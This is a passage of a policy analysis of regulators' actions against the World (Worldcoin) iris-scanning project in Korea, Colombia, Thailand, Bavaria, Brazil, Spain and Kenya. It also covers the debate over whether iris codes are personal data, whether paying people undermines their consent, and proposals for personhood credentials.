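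On 25 September 2024, the PIPC fined the foundation 725 million won and Tools for Humanity 379 million won, about $830,000 in total. It found that the foundation had not properly told people why it was collecting their data or how long the data would be kept, had not obtained the separate consent that Korean law requires for sensitive data, and had no procedure for deleting iris codes. Both organizations had sent data abroad, to Germany among other countries, without telling users who would receive it. Tools for Humanity had not properly checked whether app users were under 14.

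The foundation argued that iris codes were anonymous because nobody could use them to identify a specific person. The PIPC rejected this, reasoning that the project computed each code directly from a person's eye, that the code was unique and unchangeable, and that the project linked it internally to a World ID. The project keeps iris codes off its public ledger, but if its own systems still link the codes to World IDs, this protects users only from outsiders.

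The commission ordered the companies to correct these failings but did not order them to leave. Tools for Humanity welcomed the decision and said it had already fixed the weaknesses, according to The Block's *South Korea fines Worldcoin and Tools For Humanity for data privacy violations* (2024). The fine was about $28 per person scanned, less than the value of the tokens given for a single scan, which Kenya's ODPC had put at $45. A company willing to pay users that much could treat such a fine as a cost of business, so the corrective orders probably mattered more.

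### Closures in Indonesia, Colombia and Thailand

In May 2025, Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs suspended the project's registration as an online service. Indonesia requires online services to register with the ministry, which said that one local company behind the project had not registered and that the service was using another company's registration. Because the suspension was based on registration rather than privacy, the ministry could act within days of public complaints, without first deciding whether anyone's consent was valid. But a registration fault is easy to fix, and fixing it would leave the questions about iris scans unresolved.

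Colombia issued the most complete order. The project began scanning there in the first half of 2024, and nearly two million people had registered before the authorities intervened, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. On 3 October 2025, less than two months after World opened its largest shop in Bogotá, the Superintendency of Industry and Commerce (SIC) ordered the project to immediately and permanently close every operation in the country that processed personal data. It also ordered the foundation and Tools for Humanity to delete all the sensitive data they had collected, including iris codes.

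The SIC found that the companies had no valid authorisation from users, no adequate security for sensitive data and no procedure for handling requests about it. Moss (2026), in *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation*, reports that consent was central to the ruling. The SIC held that a company cannot make consent to biometric processing conditional on economic incentives that affect a person's will. It also held that encrypting or splitting up biometric data does not make it anonymous if the system can still single someone out. By that reasoning, an order to erase biometric data would cover SMPC shares in such a system, a point that is unclear in Kenya's published deletion notice.

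On 18 June 2026, the SIC rejected the companies' appeals and upheld the closure in full. Marcasur's *Colombia Confirms Definitive Closure of World Foundation*, an account by a Colombian law firm, says no appeal remains within the administrative process, which leaves room for a challenge in court. Moss writes, less precisely, that the decision ended any further appeal.

In November 2025, Thailand's data protection regulator objected to the exchange of tokens for iris scans and ordered the project to stop scanning and delete the data of 1.2 million people. That is more than three times the number of people scanned in Kenya before the project was suspended there. Where countries waited longer to act, the project had far more data to erase. In Thailand and Colombia, most people enrolled after Kenya, Spain and Portugal had published their objections.

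### The cases side by side

The table lists the actions in order of date, with the latest reported position as of December 2026.

| Place | Date | Body | Power | Duration | Main ground | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kenya | 2 August 2023; judgment 5 May 2025 | Interior ministry; High Court | General suspension; judicial review | No end date | Invalid consent, no adequate DPIA | Deletion confirmed in January 2026; return possible on conditions |
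| Spain | 6 March 2024 | AEPD | GDPR, Article 66 | Three months, then a promise | Poor information, minors, no way to withdraw | Halt expired; new warning in 2026 |
| Portugal | 25 March 2024 | CNPD | Urgent provisional measure | 90 days | Minors, no way to delete data | Halt expired; Bavaria recognised as lead |
| Hong Kong | 22 May 2024 | PCPD | Enforcement notice | No end date | Excessive images, unfair collection | Ordered to cease |
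| South Korea | 25 September 2024 | PIPC | Fine and corrective orders | One-off fine | Poor notice, no separate consent | No order to stop |
| Bavaria | December 2024 | BayLDA | GDPR powers of the lead authority | Permanent erasure | Storage and reuse of iris codes | Erasure due once the decision is final |
| Brazil | 23 January 2025 | ANPD | Preventive measure | No end date | Payment for scans | Ban kept; request to resume refused |
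| Indonesia | May 2025 | Communication ministry | Registration rules | No end date | Faulty registration | Suspended |
| Philippines | 23 September 2025 | NPC | Cease-and-desist order | No end date | Payment, excessive collection | Ordered to stop; company said it would seek reconsideration |
| Colombia | 3 October 2025 | SIC | Closure order | Permanent | Payment, unclear purposes | Upheld in June 2026 |
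| Thailand | November 2025 | Data protection regulator | Stop and deletion order | Permanent deletion | Payment for scans | Ordered to delete |

The regulators that acted in 2024 mostly objected to what the project told people and whom it scanned, problems a company can fix with translated forms and age checks. From January 2025, when Brazil's authority, the ANPD, suspended payment for scans, most regulators that acted objected to the reward itself. In *Voto 11*, the ANPD later kept that ban and added a daily fine for breaking it, and in *Voto 19* it refused a request to resume in a changed format. Kenya's High Court had already questioned the free tokens in January 2024.

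### Whether Kenya was first

Kenya's interior ministry shut the project down on 2 August 2023, months before Spain announced its ban in 2024. Some press accounts nevertheless call Spain the first country to ban the scans. On the day of the Spanish announcement, *AEPD orders Worldcoin to halt data processing* (2024), a news item from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, listed Kenya among the places where officials had already opened inquiries or taken action.

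Spain was the first country in the European Union to stop the scans, but its data protection authority, the AEPD, was probably not the first in the world to do so. By the company's own account, the ODPC's first direction stopped the scans in Kenya in July 2022, some 20 months before the AEPD acted. That halt did not last, so Spain may have been the first place where a regulator's order alone was enough to keep the scans stopped.

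The threat of a large fine may explain part of the difference. The AEPD warned the company that it could be fined up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher, if it disobeyed. Kenya's Data Protection Act caps fines at 5 million shillings or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. At the exchange rate the ODPC used in 2023, 5 million shillings was about $32,000, roughly the amount the project gave out for every 700 people it scanned.

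### What Kenya's route added

Kenya's High Court ruled on the merits because civil society groups brought the case. In other countries, the company usually went to court to lift a regulator's order. The Spanish court ruled only on an emergency request. In the Dominican Republic, the Superior Administrative Court rejected the foundation's claim that a consumer protection agency had violated its fundamental rights, according to Caribbean Focus. In Kenya, Justice Aburili relied on a constitutional right that binds private companies, so her reasoning could also apply to other firms that collect biometric data, whatever the regulator decides.

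The suit also protected the case from a change in official policy, since it continued after the public prosecutor dropped the criminal investigation. An order that depends only on a regulator's view is more vulnerable to such a change, as World's complaint about new leadership at the Philippine commission suggests.

But the Kenyan process was slow. More than 15 months passed between the ODPC's first letter and the suspension, while Hong Kong's regulator took less than six months from its first covert visit to its final notice. The ODPC did not confirm that the data had been deleted until nearly two and a half years after the scanning stopped. Kenya also imposed no fine, and the Kenyan judgment contains less evidence about what happened at the scanning sites than the Hong Kong findings do.

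## Whether iris-based proof of personhood can be lawful

In December 2024, the Bavarian Data Protection Authority ruled on whether the system itself was legal, a question Spain and Portugal had left to it. It concluded that the Worldcoin Foundation had no legal basis for keeping people's iris codes, whole or split into shares, and comparing new users' codes with them. But it did not ban iris-based proof of personhood, and it assumed that the foundation could make the system lawful within two months by asking for proper consent.

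### Bavaria's orders and the appeal

The authority reprimanded the foundation for storing iris codes as plain text from 24 July 2023 to 14 May 2024. It assessed the database's security over about 80 years, because an 18-year-old who enrols may live that long and cannot replace their irises. It reasoned that skilled attackers or a future government might gain access in that time, and that firewalls and access rules would not be enough. It added that someone could reconstruct fragments of an iris image from a plain-text code, which might in some cases reveal an eye disease.

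The deadlines for the other main orders run from the date the decision becomes final. Within one week, the foundation must erase the iris codes and SMPC shares it collected between 24 July 2023 and 13 December 2024. It must also stop comparing newcomers with stored data until it has met two further orders. It has one month to offer people a way to have their data erased, and two months to obtain explicit consent for storage and later comparisons.

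If the foundation ignored every order, the penalty payments would total €440,000. The authority set the eight largest at €50,000 each, the most Bavarian law allows. It also reserved the right to impose GDPR fines, which could be far larger, and noted that storing several million people's codes insecurely for almost a year was not obviously a minor breach.

The orders may also cover people outside Europe, because they apply to data processed in connection with the foundation's Munich subsidiary, wherever the users live. The authority expected the foundation to lose "a large proportion" of all the codes it had collected.

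None of this takes effect while an appeal is pending. The company told the authority (BayLDA) that it would appeal, according to BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024). ID Tech reports that the foundation has appealed, asking whether its technology counts as anonymisation under EU law. The administrative court in Ansbach has jurisdiction, and no ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

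In January 2026, Tools for Humanity told Spain's regulator that its German company had been the sole controller for Orb scans of people in Spain since October 2025, and that the foundation no longer processed data. The Bavarian orders name only the foundation, so if the project has made the same change elsewhere in Europe, the Bavarian authority may need a new decision to stop the current scans.

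### Whether an iris code identifies anyone

If iris codes are not personal data, the GDPR does not apply to them, and the foundation needs neither consent nor a way to erase them. The foundation argued that the codes do not identify anyone because it does not link them to a name, a World ID or any other identifier. It said that outsiders could not produce a matching code without an Orb and its unpublished algorithm. It also claimed that it only sorted people into new and existing users.

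The Bavarian authority replied that identifying people does not require knowing their names. It gave the example of a shop that uses face recognition to show each returning customer different advertisements, even if it does not know who they are. World also tells people apart and treats them differently when it recognises an eye and refuses a second registration.

The authority also rejected the comparison with sorting. Software that sorts people by eye colour reads the colour directly from the image and needs no record of anyone else. World's software ignores such shared features and looks for the pattern that distinguishes one person from all others, which requires comparing that pattern with stored ones.

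The foundation relied on *Breyer*, a 2016 judgment about temporary IP addresses. In it the EU's Court of Justice said that data are not personal if linking them to someone would be illegal or practically impossible. The authority answered that a temporary IP address stops pointing to anyone once it expires, while an iris code represents the same person for life.

The authority argued as a fallback that the foundation could link codes to names by computing codes from good photographs on social media. This is its weakest argument, because the foundation had objected that ordinary photographs lack the necessary resolution and infrared light, and the authority cited no test in which anyone had matched such a photograph to a World code. But the authority's main argument does not depend on linking codes to names, because the system recognises a person whose eyes it has scanned before, whether or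 not anyone can name that person.

The authority applied the same reasoning to SMPC shares. Because the companies holding the two sets of shares had to follow the foundation's instructions, the authority treated the arrangement as little different from one organisation keeping two databases. It also pointed out that the foundation recognised people every day by adding up partial results, without needing to merge the shares.

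Damien Kieran, the chief privacy officer of Tools for Humanity, told Euronews (2024) that the decision concerned a period when the project stored iris codes in a database, and that it had since stopped. Outside organisations now hold the shares. This could matter on appeal, because the authority accepted that the answer might be different if an independent third party held some of the shares in its own right.

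The project also gets some help from a later judgment, *EDPS v SRB* (2025), in which the Court of Justice held that data stripped of direct identifiers are not necessarily personal for every organisation that receives them. A university holding one list of numbers that is meaningless on its own might therefore hold no personal data. That argument is harder to extend to whoever runs the whole system, since that organisation still learns whether the person at the Orb has enrolled before.

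### What happens when someone leaves

Suppose an online forum bans Ana, a user with a World ID. She asks World to erase her iris code, then returns to an Orb. The software finds no match and gives her a second World ID, which the forum treats as belonging to a stranger. She would have escaped the ban even if World cancelled her first ID, and if World left it active, she would now have two.

This is why the foundation wanted to keep codes regardless of what users later decided. It argued that participation was voluntary and that only long-term storage made sense. The authority replied that participation stopped being voluntary once users enrolled. The consent form covered only the scan and the initial comparison, so users could withdraw consent only in the few minutes to few days between ticking the box and visiting the Orb.

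From 2 April to 8 May 2024, the foundation had let people erase their codes. It withdrew the option when it introduced SMPC, arguing that shares were not personal data. The authority said a voluntary option was not enough because the foundation could remove it at any time.

The authority then considered the project's reasons for permanent storage one by one. It said that World can keep bots out by storing the codes only of people who still have a World ID. Someone who leaves loses their ID and gets a new one if they return, so nobody holds two at once.

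For bans, it proposed that before erasing a person's code, World ask the connected services whether they had blocked that person. In Ana's case, the forum would confirm that it had, and World would keep her code. People whom no service had blocked could have their codes erased, instead of being placed under what the authority called "general suspicion".

This would be harder to run than the authority suggests. Services block users by nullifier, a number that the user's phone calculates separately for each service so that services cannot match their records. Without the phone's secret key, World cannot work out which nullifiers are Ana's, so it would need her help to find the ban she wants to escape. World could instead keep its own record linking her code to her accounts, but that would weaken the privacy the design is meant to provide.

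The authority held that explicit consent was the only exception that could permit World to store iris codes. If Ana withdraws her consent, that exception no longer covers her, even if the forum has banned her. The proposal shows that World does not need to keep everyone's code, but it is unclear what legal basis World would have for keeping Ana's after she withdraws consent.

The authority thought temporary storage would be enough for the token payments. It said that, with the token worth about $2, nobody would treat repeat enrolment as a source of income if they had to wait before enrolling again. That reasoning seems to rest on the price of one token, but a reward of 25 tokens, as in Kenya, would have been worth about $50. A waiting period would still limit how often someone could collect it.

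Some uses remain difficult under any of these solutions. If a website holds a vote with one ballot per person, Ana could vote, leave World ID, enrol again and vote a second time. A waiting period longer than the vote would prevent this, but it would also delay the erasure she requested. A lawful version of World ID can probably guarantee that each person holds only one ID at a time, but not that they have never held another.

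### Whether a company can pay for consent

Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, dealt with payment most directly. In January 2025 it issued a preventive measure that barred the project from offering people in Brazil cryptocurrency or any other compensation for iris scans. Brazilian law requires consent to the use of sensitive data to be free, informed and specific. The ANPD reasoned that money could interfere with a person's free choice, especially when poverty made the payment matter more. It also regarded people's inability to have their biometric data deleted as a serious problem.

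The measure, which the ANPD upheld when Tools for Humanity challenged it, did not forbid unpaid scans.

Kenya's High Court took a similar view of how tokens affect poor people, but its order refers specifically to consent induced by cryptocurrency. Shopping vouchers might therefore fall outside the order's wording, although the judge's reasoning would almost certainly apply to them. The Brazilian measure clearly covers them. This difference now matters in practice because Tools for Humanity planned, for its return to Spain, to replace tokens with digital subscriptions and benefits from local or online services.

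A defender of the project could reply that an informed adult can still consent freely when offered a small payment. Medical researchers pay healthy volunteers, and someone who turns down the offer is no worse off than before. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board left room for this view by accepting that the GDPR does not rule out all incentives, but it said that the controller must show that consent was still freely given.

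The reply is persuasive where its conditions hold, but staff in Kenya did not always inform people properly. The project also offered $45 without distinguishing between people for whom it may be a minor bonus and people for whom it may be decisive.

The Bavarian authority was more concerned with what people gave up in return for a reward. The foundation rewarded them for enrolling, then kept their iris codes without consent and gave them no way to withdraw. The authority said this combination gave the impression that the foundation "wishes to buy" the codes, and cited the EU law principle that personal data are not a commodity. It did not decide whether consent to the scan itself was valid.

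A paid volunteer in a medical trial can normally withdraw. If World's users could do the same, the payment would look more like compensation for a visit than the price of a permanent record. Ending the payments would also remove one of the project's reasons for refusing to erase records, because there would be no reward to collect twice.

### Spain's warning about necessity

Tools for Humanity wrote to the AEPD on 23 January 2026 to say it would reopen in Spain the following month, at a new site in Barcelona. The company said its newer system anonymised data once they left the Orb, so it no longer transferred or stored sensitive data.

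The AEPD replied with its *Advertencia* (2026). Under the GDPR, a regulator can issue a warning when planned processing may break the law, without first establishing that it would. The warning did not forbid the scans, but Tools for Humanity postponed the relaunch.

The AEPD thought the iris code might still be biometric data, since the Orb computes it from a person's body and World uses it to check that the person is unique. It cited the company's own claim that the Orb "can distinguish you from the rest" without storing personal data. It also questioned how much control users gain when their data move to "your device". It said "your device" seems in practice to mean the company's app, which users must go through to reach their data.

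Tools for Humanity supplied impact assessments, but the AEPD found that they did not resolve whether the scans were necessary and proportionate. If several methods are equally effective, the company must choose the least intrusive and consider whether one without biometrics would be enough. The AEPD noted that checking a person against a record on their own device can often be less intrusive than searching for them in many people's records. It also could not find the legal basis for the biometric processing in the company's privacy documents.

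Under the AEPD's "equally effective" test, the company could meet this part of the law by showing that no other method detects repeat enrolments as well as iris scans do, and that the service in question needs to detect them. Hong Kong's regulator had not named an alternative that detects repeat enrolments. The Bavarian authority mentioned captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, but did not decide whether they worked as well.

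### The case for personhood credentials

The best-known argument for such checks is *Personhood credentials* by Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), a group from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and other organisations. They argue that websites have long relied on bots being clumsy or expensive, and that AI is removing both obstacles. OpenAI's chief executive co-founded Tools for Humanity, but the argument does not depend on World's product.

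"Personhood Credentials" sets two conditions for proof of personhood. An issuer must give each person at most one credential and make it hard to pass on. Services must not be able to trace a person from one website to another, even if they cooperate with the issuer. Neither condition requires an iris scan, and an issuer could rely on government records, for example. The paper favours having several issuers so that no single one controls who can take part online.

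If five issuers each allowed one credential per person, someone could hold five. That would be too many for an election, but the limit would still stop a spammer who needs ten thousand accounts. The Bavarian authority raised the problem that if most services required a World ID, a newcomer wrongly matched with an existing user could lose access to all of them. Having several issuers would make this problem less severe.

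The main alternatives differ in how they detect someone who has enrolled before:

| Method | How it limits repeat enrolment | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iris scan | Compares each newcomer with everyone enrolled | Needs a lasting record of bodies |
| Passport or national ID | Accepts each document once | Excludes people without papers; some people have two passports |
| Vouching by other members | Looks for suspicious patterns of connections | Favours the well connected; groups can invent members |
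| Face check on a phone | Usually does not | Shows a live person, not a unique one |

Government documents are the strongest alternative to iris scans for many purposes, because most states already register people. EU countries are due to offer their residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. But a state can refuse to issue credentials, and people who fear their government may prefer a private issuer.

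Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the principle of limiting each person to one identity. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), he argues that people protect themselves by keeping separate accounts for separate parts of their lives. If every service allows only one account per person, they lose that option, and a government or employer could force them to reveal everything tied to their single ID. Zero-knowledge proofs do not prevent this, because the government or employer can pressure the person who holds the key. Buterin prefers a system with several ID issuers, in which getting a few identities is easy but getting thousands is hard.

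No method can ensure that the person who enrolled is the one using the credential. Even if the iris scan works perfectly, someone can enroll and then rent out the phone that holds the credential.

### World's products of 2026

In 2026 World has offered its checks for Zoom calls, banks and AI agents, and the case for an iris database depends on the use. On a business call, as in the Arup case, comparing one face with one stored image is usually enough. Banks already have to identify their customers. A uniqueness check could help them catch one person opening accounts under several false names, but it would do little to confirm that a returning customer is who they claim to be.

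AI agents are a better reason to count people, because one buyer could get around a per-agent limit on concert tickets by sending thousands of agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending existing login standards so that an agent can prove who authorised it and what it may do. That would make a person answerable for an agent without a biometric check. But sellers could use it to limit purchases per person only if each buyer had a single underlying identity, though for tickets a payment card or an identity document may be close enough to one.

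### How the Kenyan case bears on the debate

Kenyan lawyers and commentators have used the case mainly to argue about oversight. The Katiba Institute did so in court, Mureithi drew lessons for other projects from the parliamentary inquiry, and Walubengo wrote about the limits of registration.

Adler and colleagues concentrate on what a credential reveals once someone has it. Much of the harm alleged in Kenya came earlier, from the way operators enrolled people, and better cryptography would not have prevented it.

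Government supervision is not a complete answer either. *Personhood Credentials* (Ide and Sharma, 2025), an interview study of 23 internet users in the United States and Europe, recommends that governments supervise the issuing of credentials. But Kenya's regulator registered the company despite its own doubts.
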